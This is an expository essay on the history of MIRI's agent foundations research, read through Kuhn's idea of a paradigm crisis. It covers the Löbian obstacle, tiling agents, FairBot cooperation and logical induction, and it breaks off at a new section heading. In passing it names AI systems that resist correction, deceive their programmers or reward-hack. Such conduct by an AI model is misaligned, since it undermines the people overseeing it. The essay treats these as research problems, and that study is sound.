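# Did agent-foundations alignment research reach a paradigm crisis before the turn to prosaic alignment?

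## What agent foundations was, and what Kuhn meant by a crisis

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it actually want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states it as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" The problem gets harder as systems become more capable. A capable agent can meet a stated goal in ways nobody foresaw, and almost any goal gives it some reason to gather resources and resist correction.

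Agent foundations approaches this problem through mathematics. Its researchers ask how an ideal agent should reason, decide, trust its successors and accept correction, and they ask this before anyone knows how to build one. Most of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He then came to fear what superintelligent systems might do, and the institute turned to that danger.

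Prosaic alignment researchers, by contrast, assume that advanced AI will come from scaling up existing machine-learning methods, and they look for ways to align such systems. By 2024 most alignment researchers worked this way, while MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and moved into policy. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "crisis" a definite enough meaning that we can at least partly answer whether the mathematical programme broke down first or researchers simply moved on to other work.

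| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute takes the name MIRI |
| December 2014 | MIRI publishes the agent foundations agenda |
| July 2016 | MIRI announces a second agenda, on machine learning, to run in parallel |
| 2017 | MIRI starts a separate, engineering-heavy programme, the "2017 research directions" |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces that its results will stay internal unless it decides to release them |
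| 2020 | MIRI states that the 2017 research directions have "largely failed" |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | MIRI announces that policy and public communication come first, and closes its agent foundations team |

The entry for 2020 refers to MIRI's verdict on its 2017 programme, not on the agent foundations agenda. MIRI never published most of the 2017 programme.

### The agenda of 2014

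Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the agenda, which MIRI released on 23 December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that it had since changed the title, which gave the agenda the name "agent foundations", to distinguish this work from its new agenda on machine learning.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They saw three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, since early designs will contain mistakes. The first challenge yielded the most questions that researchers could start on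 immediately, such as how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein based much of their argument for starting with theory on an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the seemingly relevant parts of the board would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive testing and intuition are not enough for a system more inventive than its designers, who also need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system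 solves it. Explaining why a system works requires an actual design, but they argued that specifying the problem could not wait for one.

Agent foundations researchers used computer chess as their example of success. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. Nobody can run that search, but it defines what practical chess programs approximate.

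They had a closer model in Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction (1964). A predictor receives bits from an environment it knows nothing about. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones more weight. In the standard form, a program *n* bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. The predictor drops the hypotheses that contradict the bits seen so far and predicts the next bit from the rest. Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg turned the result into a measure of how well an agent does across environments in general. Soares and Fallenstein wrote of that measure, "This is the type of formalization we are looking for".

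They also thought it left out a great deal. Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world it predicts, connected to it only by a stream of bits, while a real agent is part of its world and runs on that world's physics. The agenda's open technical problems included determining which possible environments contain the agent and what makes one of them simpler than another.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI system to face, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. A theory with no claims about how people will build AI does not become false when they build it in an unexpected way, though it may become less useful.

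### Kuhn's sequence

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced his central idea to a year he spent among social scientists, who argued openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom did, and Kuhn doubted that this was because they had firmer answers. He concluded that physicists and chemists had paradigms, which are achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that serve, for a time, as models of good problems and solutions.

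Under a paradigm, researchers do what Kuhn called normal science. They solve puzzles and assume the puzzles have solutions; when someone fails, colleagues blame the researcher, not the theory. An anomaly is a violation of expectation, so it can appear only where a paradigm has created precise expectations. If anomalies remain unresolved long enough, a crisis may follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* defines a crisis as practitioners' loss of confidence that the paradigm can solve its most worrying puzzles. In the case that interested Kuhn most, a rival paradigm then replaces the old one.

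The chemistry of burning shows the whole sequence. Eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Black, Henry Cavendish, Joseph Priestley and Carl Scheele all believed this and often used the theory to design experiments. Until 1756 most chemists also thought that air was the only gas, and that two samples could differ only in their impurities. That year Black showed that "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, was consistently different from ordinary air. Chemists quickly developed better techniques for telling gases apart, and soon they had found more gases with more properties than they could consistently fit to the theory. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, phlogiston theory had almost as many versions as there were chemists working on gases.

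Weight was also a problem for the phlogiston theory, because metals get heavier when roasted, although the theory held that they lose phlogiston. Some chemists had known about the weight gain for centuries without worrying much, since wood and most other natural bodies lose weight in the fire, and weight did not have to measure quantity of matter. Then the balance became a standard tool, and as chemists gradually accepted Newton's theory of gravity, they concluded that more weight must mean more matter. They still kept the phlogiston theory but adjusted it, suggesting that phlogiston might have negative weight or that particles of fire might enter the metal as phlogiston left. Early in 1772 the French Academy heard a paper devoted to the question, and at the end of that year Antoine Lavoisier gave the Academy's secretary the sealed note that led towards his oxygen theory.

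The weight gain had not changed, but it went from a harmless oddity to a source of crisis because the surrounding science had changed. Even then, Priestley considered the puzzle solved, while Lavoisier took the weight gain as a counterexample.

Kuhn insisted that unsolved problems alone do not amount to a crisis. For sixty years Newton's theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone listened. In 1750 Clairaut found that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Newton's theory really was wrong about Mercury's orbit, yet astronomers set that discrepancy aside until general relativity removed it. Every paradigm always has such problems, and its researchers would have nothing to do without them.

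Kuhn also insisted that scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it. In his account, someone who rejects a paradigm without a replacement has left science. Not every crisis ends in a revolution. Sometimes the old methods turn out to solve the problem, and sometimes researchers label the problem and leave it for a later generation with better tools.

In the postscript he added in 1969, Kuhn wrote that a community going through a revolution may have fewer than twenty-five members, which allows for a case as small as MIRI's. He also wrote that a crisis may come from outside the community, when an instrument or a law from one specialty upsets the work of another. Language models could in principle have done that to agent foundations.

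### Four checks

A claim that agent foundations reached a crisis before the field turned away has to pass four checks.

1. Did its researchers share a paradigm? A common list of problems is too little. The paradigm of a mature science, as Kuhn described it in 1969, also supplies clues to the solutions and assures a clever practitioner of success.
2. Did they meet anomalies, or only hard puzzles? In Kuhn's main examples the breakdown came on problems that earlier work had given people every reason to think solved, or nearly solved. Failure with a new sort of problem, he wrote, is "often disappointing but never surprising".
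3. Did the practitioners themselves lose confidence in the framework? Criticism on its own proves little. Leibniz attacked Newton's absolute space on logical grounds, and his objection lay dormant for well over a century because it touched no difficulty that physicists were having. Gloom about time or money proves little either, since a researcher can think a theory sound and still expect it to arrive too late.
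4. Did all this happen before the prosaic turn, the shift of most alignment researchers and money to prosaic alignment?

### Could a field without a paradigm have a crisis?

Many people in alignment would question whether agent foundations had a shared paradigm. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on what their subject is or how to approach it. Dovetail, an agent foundations group, notes that people often describe its field the same way.

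By 2022 alignment had at least three competing research directions: agent foundations, prosaic alignment, and assistance games, Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. They used different concepts and methods, and there was no agreed standard for choosing among them. The disagreement has continued. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and its central claim is that a measure that promotes one can set back another. A crisis in Kuhn's sense involves losing faith in a paradigm, so alignment could not have had one if it never had a paradigm.

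This objection seems decisive against the idea that alignment as a whole went through a crisis, but it is much weaker against the idea that agent foundations did, because Kuhn came to attach paradigms to groups of people rather than to subjects. He wrote that each competing school in an immature field has something much like a paradigm of its own. MIRI's researchers had a written list of problems and a few admired models, including Shannon's and Solomonoff's. They could also borrow standards of proof from logic and probability theory. Kuhn allowed that some fields, such as biochemistry, arise by recombining mature specialties and so escape the usual disorderly start.

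However, the borrowed standard of proof could only establish whether a theorem was true. Agent foundations had no accepted test of whether a theorem brought anyone closer to an aligned machine. Dovetail describes researchers as broadly agreeing on a cluster of problems while still looking for a paradigm to deal with them, which seems about right. That much agreement is enough for the paradigm of a school, but well short of what Kuhn required of a mature science.

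Kuhn's history of electricity suggests that a school establishes a paradigm by producing results that impress people with other approaches, on problems they also consider important. Some alignment researchers have instead taken "preparadigmatic" to mean that they should put a lot of effort into explaining their frames to one another until a common view forms. In the early eighteenth century there were nearly as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Those who thought of it as a fluid tried to bottle it, and produced the Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than any other argument to win the field over, though his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. For agent foundations, the people to impress would include researchers who never accepted MIRI's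 premises.

Kuhn observed that research in a crisis looks very much like research before a first paradigm, with many rival versions of a theory and arguments about fundamentals. Disagreement among agent foundations researchers in 2021, for example, could therefore mean either that the field was in crisis or that it had never had a paradigm. To show that there was a crisis, one has to find an earlier period of agreement.

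Kuhn's scheme may also be the wrong tool for this question. It rests largely on the case studies in his own book, and sceptics in the alignment field have asked for a study that defines terms like "normal science" in measurable ways and tests them on data from the 1960s onwards. Kuhn reported that a sympathetic reader had found the book using "paradigm" in at least twenty-two different ways. Late in his career, he moved from a historical philosophy of science to an evolutionary one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*.

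It is also doubtful that Kuhn's account fits alignment. Physicists in a revolution may disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers want to build a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and are mostly confused about how to do it. A theory of agents may also turn out to be more like biology than like physics, with its few elegant laws. And for most of the period there were no capable artificial agents to study, so researchers had few observations that could contradict their ideas. These are good reasons not to use "crisis" to explain what happened. They matter less for the four checks, which concern what researchers believed and when, because the documents can show that whether or not Kuhn was right about science in general.

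### Two dates for the prosaic turn

The turn to prosaic alignment, broadly defined, began in 2016. It became much faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a narrower definition dates the turn from then. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. The five problems were harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (scoring well through a loophole), supervision of tasks that people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. Machine-learning researchers could work on all of them with existing systems.

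MIRI took part in the early phase. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, under two headings taken from the 2014 agenda: specifying values and tolerating errors. The theory of reliable agents, where Soares and Fallenstein had found the most to do, was not a heading in the new document and stayed with agent foundations. MIRI planned to pursue both agendas side by side, so the new one was not a sign that it had lost faith in the old.

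What the evidence can show depends on when the turn is dated. On the broad dating, a paradigm would have had to form, meet its anomalies and lose its adherents' trust between 2013 and 2016, and MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda less than nineteen months after the agent-foundations agenda was published. Kuhn's crises could develop quickly, but they occurred in paradigms with a long record of success. The narrow dating allows almost ten years for this process. It also places everything MIRI's researchers said between 2017 and 2022 before the turn, so their statements could be evidence of an earlier crisis. On the broad dating, the same statements came after the turn had begun, and any loss of confidence they express may have been one of its effects.

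## Results on self-trust and mathematical uncertainty, 2013 to 2016

On either dating, agent foundations could lose a paradigm only if its early work had established one. Its best-known early results are about how an agent can trust another reasoner like itself and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved.

### What the agenda asked for

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that passed four tests. A problem had to be concrete enough to allow immediate progress. It had to be one that few other people were working on, so they left out program verification even though they thought it crucial. It had to help make systems aligned, not just more capable, because they feared that someone might build a powerful system before anyone had the tools to use it safely. It also had to be a problem that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. An automated engineer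 could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first, but if a system had a motive to deceive its programmers, they could hardly rely on it to work out how to remove that motive.

This last test gave Soares and Fallenstein a further reason to start with theory. People can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning because they know what the ideal is. Before probability theory existed, they could only have asked for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", which is much harder to delegate. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that practice has often come before theory, but thought that order too dangerous where mistakes can kill people.

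One commenter discussing *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the web forum LessWrong doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The commenter thought that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and had found even a primitive prototype very valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI's theorists had no prototype, so they could test an idea only by trying to prove something about it, and this worked best on the topics closest to mathematical logic.

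Two of those topics were probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, which Soares and Fallenstein called logical uncertainty, and trust in smarter successors, which they called "Vingean reflection" after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agenda also covered realistic world-models, decision theory, corrigibility (an agent's willingness to accept correction) and the learning of human values. MIRI supported it with six papers that went into more detail. Soares and Fallenstein offered the open problems as a guide for outside researchers.

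### The Löbian obstacle

People may reach superintelligence indirectly, by building a less intelligent system that improves itself or designs its successors. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judges the later ones. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies this problem. The agenda compares a military drone, whose obedience to the rules of engagement engineers might verify with existing methods, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war and will come up with strategies nobody expected.

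A parent agent cannot check a smarter successor by working out in advance everything it will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The parent needs a more abstract argument, roughly that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. MIRI's researchers began with agents that act only on proofs, because engineers often use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

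Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first in November 2012 with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. The obvious way to build such an agent is to have it demand a proof that each action is safe, but this approach runs into problems.

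1. The parent reasons in a formal theory *T*, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. The proposed successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory.
3. The parent cannot list the successor's future actions, so it argues in general terms. The successor will do *b* only if *T* proves "*b* is safe". Whatever *T* proves is true. Therefore *b* will be safe.
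4. The parent can use this argument only if it can carry it out in *T*. So *T* must prove, for each such claim φ, the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ".
5. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* already proves φ.
6. The parent can therefore trust *T* only about claims that *T* proves anyway. If *T* proved the statement in step 4 for every φ, it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

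The theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ", and suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ. Arithmetic can encode statements about its own proofs, so there is a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to "if □*L*, then φ". If *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*, since checking a proof is mechanical, and it therefore proves φ. This argument can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □φ. Since *T* also proves □φ → φ, it proves □*L* → φ. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore □*L* and φ.

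A mathematician who works in Peano arithmetic normally believes its theorems, but "the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true" is not a theorem of Peano arithmetic. Adding it gives a stronger theory (strictly, one adds a separate statement for each sentence). An agent using the stronger theory can approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, but not one that uses the stronger theory. Each successor must therefore use a weaker theory than its parent, although the purpose was to produce successors that reason better. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

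### Attempted repairs

The simplest response is to accept that each successor must use a weaker theory, and to start with a strong one. The sequence of theories begins with Peano arithmetic, *T*₀, and each later theory *T*ₙ₊₁ adds the claim that the theorems of *T*ₙ are true. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, and so on. After a hundred handovers, the current agent uses *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor under this scheme. Starting with a stronger theory allows more handovers, but each agent can still prove less than the one before.

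Another idea is to relax the rule for acting. If a proof of *A* allows an action, perhaps a proof that *A* is provable should allow it too, and so on. The mathematician Nik Weaver considered this in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and found that it fails. An agent might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without proving either half. Intuitively it should act, because each half justifies the action, but the relaxed rule does not allow it to. Weaver also examined adding a truth predicate to the theory. This makes the theory inconsistent unless the predicate excludes sentences that contain it, in which case it covers only the original theory, while the agent now reasons in the enlarged one.

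MIRI researchers found a cleverer repair, called parametric polymorphism. They added to *T* a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and a weakened principle of trust: if κ is greater than zero and *T* proves a claim about κ, then the claim holds for κ − 1. Induction on κ shows that this is safe. When κ is 0, the principle is trivially true. If all the theorems of *T* are true when κ is *n*, then the principle is true when κ is *n* + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from it.

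With this change, parent and successor can use the same theory. Suppose the successor acts only when *T* proves that things will stay safe for the next κ steps. The parent can then conclude that things will stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover, and its own step before the handover brings the total back to κ. However, the parent can secure only goals with a finite horizon of this kind, and it still cannot conclude outright that whatever its successor proves is true.

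Other repairs put conditions on the agent's environment. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that some proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove certain convenient properties. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares translated the proof into causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and showed that graphs with a specific structure are one such environment. The result helps only an agent that can first prove that its environment has the required properties.

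A practical agent will seldom have proofs about the world, so researchers naturally tried probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He had removed one argument for impossibility, but had not shown that any probabilistic agent tiles. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious, and reported that many of the same obstacles carried over directly into early probabilistic logics. They wrote that the work on these simplified logical models had produced "partial solutions".

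### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem makes self-trust difficult, but it can also make two programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so theorists expect both to defect in the usual one-round game, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would be enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

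Bárász, Christiano and four co-authors found a much more robust approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

It is not obvious what FairBot does against itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

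1. Let *P* be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves *P*. Then FairBot's search finds the proof, so FairBot cooperates, and *P* is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the definition of FairBot, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. It therefore proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves *P*.
5. Each copy's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

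Step 3 states that if a particular sentence is provable, then it is true. A parent agent needs statements of the same form to trust its successor, but it needs one for every safety claim the successor might prove, and it cannot establish them all. The two programs need only one such statement, which holds because FairBot's design makes the sentence true whenever it is provable.

FairBot also cannot be exploited. It cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will, so it never cooperates with a defector as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true things about the programs. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems, including some pairs of systems that contradict each other.

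FairBot's inventors were bothered that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it would gain more by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot while still cooperating with itself and with FairBot. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this check, which requires the extra assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

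A more serious limitation is that FairBot, as defined, may search for ever because it doesn't limit the length of proofs. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that FairBots with a limited search also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his result in 2019, according to the bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

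Researchers are still working on proofs of cooperation between programs. Critch's proof assumed that a formal system can verify a proof of a given length with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces that assumption with a theorem that allows faster, polynomial growth, and still derives cooperation between bounded programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, reports that a computer has now checked the Löbian argument. It also describes a rival approach in which programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, which its supporters consider more robust and easier to think about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes FairBot's cooperation with itself as a worked example in an appendix, which suggests the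 result has become standard material in at least part of the field.

### Prices on mathematical claims

Soares and Fallenstein explained logical uncertainty with the example of a box containing a complicated machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out. The uncertainty is logical when someone knows exactly what the machine is but still cannot work out the answer. Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of what they believe.

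In 2014 there was no satisfactory theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way of assigning initial probabilities to logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate it. Demski and Christiano had each proposed alternatives, which the agenda described as not fully satisfactory. Nobody knew which properties a method should have, or which of those properties were compatible.

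*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) answered most of this with one criterion, based on a market. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it, each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell these shares, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents.

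Suppose the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 20 cents. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat the purchase every day, and its profit grows without limit. To avoid this, the reasoner must move the two prices towards a total of $1.

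A trader can also profit from patterns. For example, about one in ten decimal digits of π appears to be a 7. If the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the *n*th decimal digit of π is 7" at 15 cents for values of *n* so large that it cannot yet compute the digit, a trader can sell those shares, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and keep an average of 5 cents on each. The price has to approach 10 cents unless some trader can find a better pattern in the digits.

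In the exact definition, a theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences each day. A "plausible world" on a given day is any assignment of true and false to sentences that does not contradict the list under the rules of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, judging by the value of its holdings across all days and all plausible worlds, there is a limit to how much it could have lost but no limit to how much it could have gained. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. A trader is polynomial-time if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

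Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets this definition. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, caps how much each one can lose, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can make almost no profit.

A surprising number of desirable properties follow from the ban on exploitation:

- The price of every sentence settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
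- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give them high prices in good time, often long before it could prove them one by one.
- When the truth of a series of sentences looks random to every fast trader, the prices approach the right frequency, as with the digits of π.
- A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own current prices. Consider a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it would be true and cheap, and at 60 cents it would be false and expensive. The price gets ever closer to 50.
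- It trusts its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it gives the sentence about 90% or more now.

The last of these results takes a different approach to a problem close to the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor can rely on its later conclusions because it never has to treat them as certainly true. But the theorem is about beliefs, so it does not show that an agent would build a successor with the same goals or leave that successor's goals alone.

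Garrabrant and colleagues did not claim that their method was practical. The algorithm has to simulate so many traders that nobody could use it for anything substantial. Its guarantees also concern the long run, and provably no general, computable rule can determine how long that is. The final price of every provable sentence is $1, and that of every refutable sentence is $0. If a program could tell how long to wait for a nearly final price, it could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones while always giving an answer, and logicians have known since the middle of the twentieth century that no program can do that. Still, MIRI's theorists admired Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run, so a computable ideal was an advance.

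MIRI treated it as a success. In *New paper* (2016), the July post that announced its machine-learning agenda, MIRI also reported "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". It planned to divide its research time about equally between the two agendas. On the broad dating, then, the prosaic turn began just after MIRI's theorists had solved one of their main problems.

### A reported solution to tiling, and later work

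In MIRI's November 2018 update, Nate Soares mentioned in passing that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". The problem belonged to the agent foundations agenda, but he found the solution while working mainly on the 2017 research directions. In a footnote, he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not spending much time writing papers.

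The paper does not seem to have appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reviews earlier work on tiling in its introduction and still describes Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason by proof, without mentioning a solution by Soares. He may well have had one, but other researchers could not check it, build on it or use it as a model for their own work without seeing it.

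Others continued to publish attempts. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a list of posts on the subject, includes two from 2018, one with probabilistic agents and one with logical inductors. Demski and his co-authors instead asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would not choose to modify itself. They used *updateless decision theory*, a proposal by Wei Dai under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent should have little need to bind its future choices, so it seems a good candidate for tiling.

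In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects the payoff. Any policy that involves self-modification then scores the same as some policy that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this theorem "not very satisfying", because an agent that makes a single decision for all time never has to trust a later self.

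In the other version, the agent makes each choice separately, which is more realistic but means that its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of what it pressed, and offers them again. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. An agent like this has good reason to modify itself. To prove that it tiles, Demski and his co-authors have to assume that no such coordination failures occur, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They also try weaker assumptions, and present all the results as sketches that need much more work before they can guide practice.

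Another approach to self-trust uses methods like those considered in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which estimate a quantity from incomplete arguments and revise the estimate when new arguments come in. Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a method from trusting itself, but how the method would work is still unclear. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends well beyond MIRI's models. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agent can form self-referring sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the tiling work as a predecessor and studies systems that must verify each proposed change to themselves. It finds a gap that better performance measures cannot close,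 and that disappears only under restrictions such as a finite set of proposals and a limit on how long each evaluation runs.

### Did these results make a paradigm?

According to Kuhn, an achievement that founds a paradigm must attract a lasting group of followers and leave them plenty of problems to solve.

The work on program cooperation best fits Kuhn's description of normal science, because at every stage people could tell whether they had solved the puzzle. FairBot cooperated with CooperateBot when it could have exploited it, and PrudentBot fixed that. Critch then replaced FairBot's unlimited proof search with a limited one. His assumptions were stronger than necessary, and later researchers weakened them. Some of the researchers came from outside MIRI, including Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who wrote with Critch on the subject in 2022.

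However, this tradition belongs at least as much to game theory as to alignment. In the 1980s, economists were writing about players that can inspect each other's programs, and Moshe Tennenholtz had already defined equilibrium for such games. Researchers can work on these puzzles without any view about superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein hoped the results would help with counterfactual reasoning, the question of what would follow if an agent did something it will not do. That is a different problem, and the results on cooperation between programs did not settle it.

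Logical induction can more plausibly be credited to agent foundations itself. It solved a problem the agenda had set, using one simple idea that yielded far more than researchers had asked for. Researchers learned more from it about what an ideal reasoner should believe than about what an ideal agent should do. Soares was fairly modest about it in 2018, when he thought it offered "at least a clue" to why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full account of probabilistic reasoning in the field.

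The case for a paradigm is weakest in the work on tiling, which comes closest to the safety problem that motivated the agenda. The LessWrong post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes a series of agents that each have to answer a hard mathematical question and design the next agent. The post gives a solution that arguably meets every stated requirement, but its author considers it a cheat and remarks that formalising the problem is "very delicate". Demski and his co-authors were also dissatisfied with one of their own theorems, though they had no reason to think it false. Researchers could check such proofs, but they still had no agreed test of whether a proof solved the problem.

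Soares came close to conceding this. He wrote that MIRI's newer programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than the agent foundations agenda did, and that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. He was recruiting for the newer programme, so he had a reason to sharpen the contrast. But he had also helped write the older agenda, and Kuhn thought a mature paradigm provides guideposts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) called *Embedded Agency*, their restatement of the field's problems, an "informal survey of obstacles".

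None of these difficulties was an anomaly, either. Löb had proved his theorem almost sixty years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about it, and their research began with the obstacle it posed. No earlier success had led them to expect an easy solution. By 2016 MIRI's theorists had added admired examples of their own to Shannon's and Solomonoff's, but they had not yet agreed on what a solution to the problem of trust between an agent and a smarter successor would look like.

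## Problems that stayed open, 2014 to 2018

Several other problems from the 2014 agenda had no result comparable to logical induction. Researchers had no formal way to say what would happen if an agent took an action that it will not in fact take. They could not design an ideal agent that lets people switch it off, and they did not know how an agent should reason about a larger world that contains it. These failures are better candidates for Kuhn's anomalies than the Löbian obstacle is, because some of them concern choices so simple that any theory of rational choice ought to get them right.

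### The five-and-ten problem

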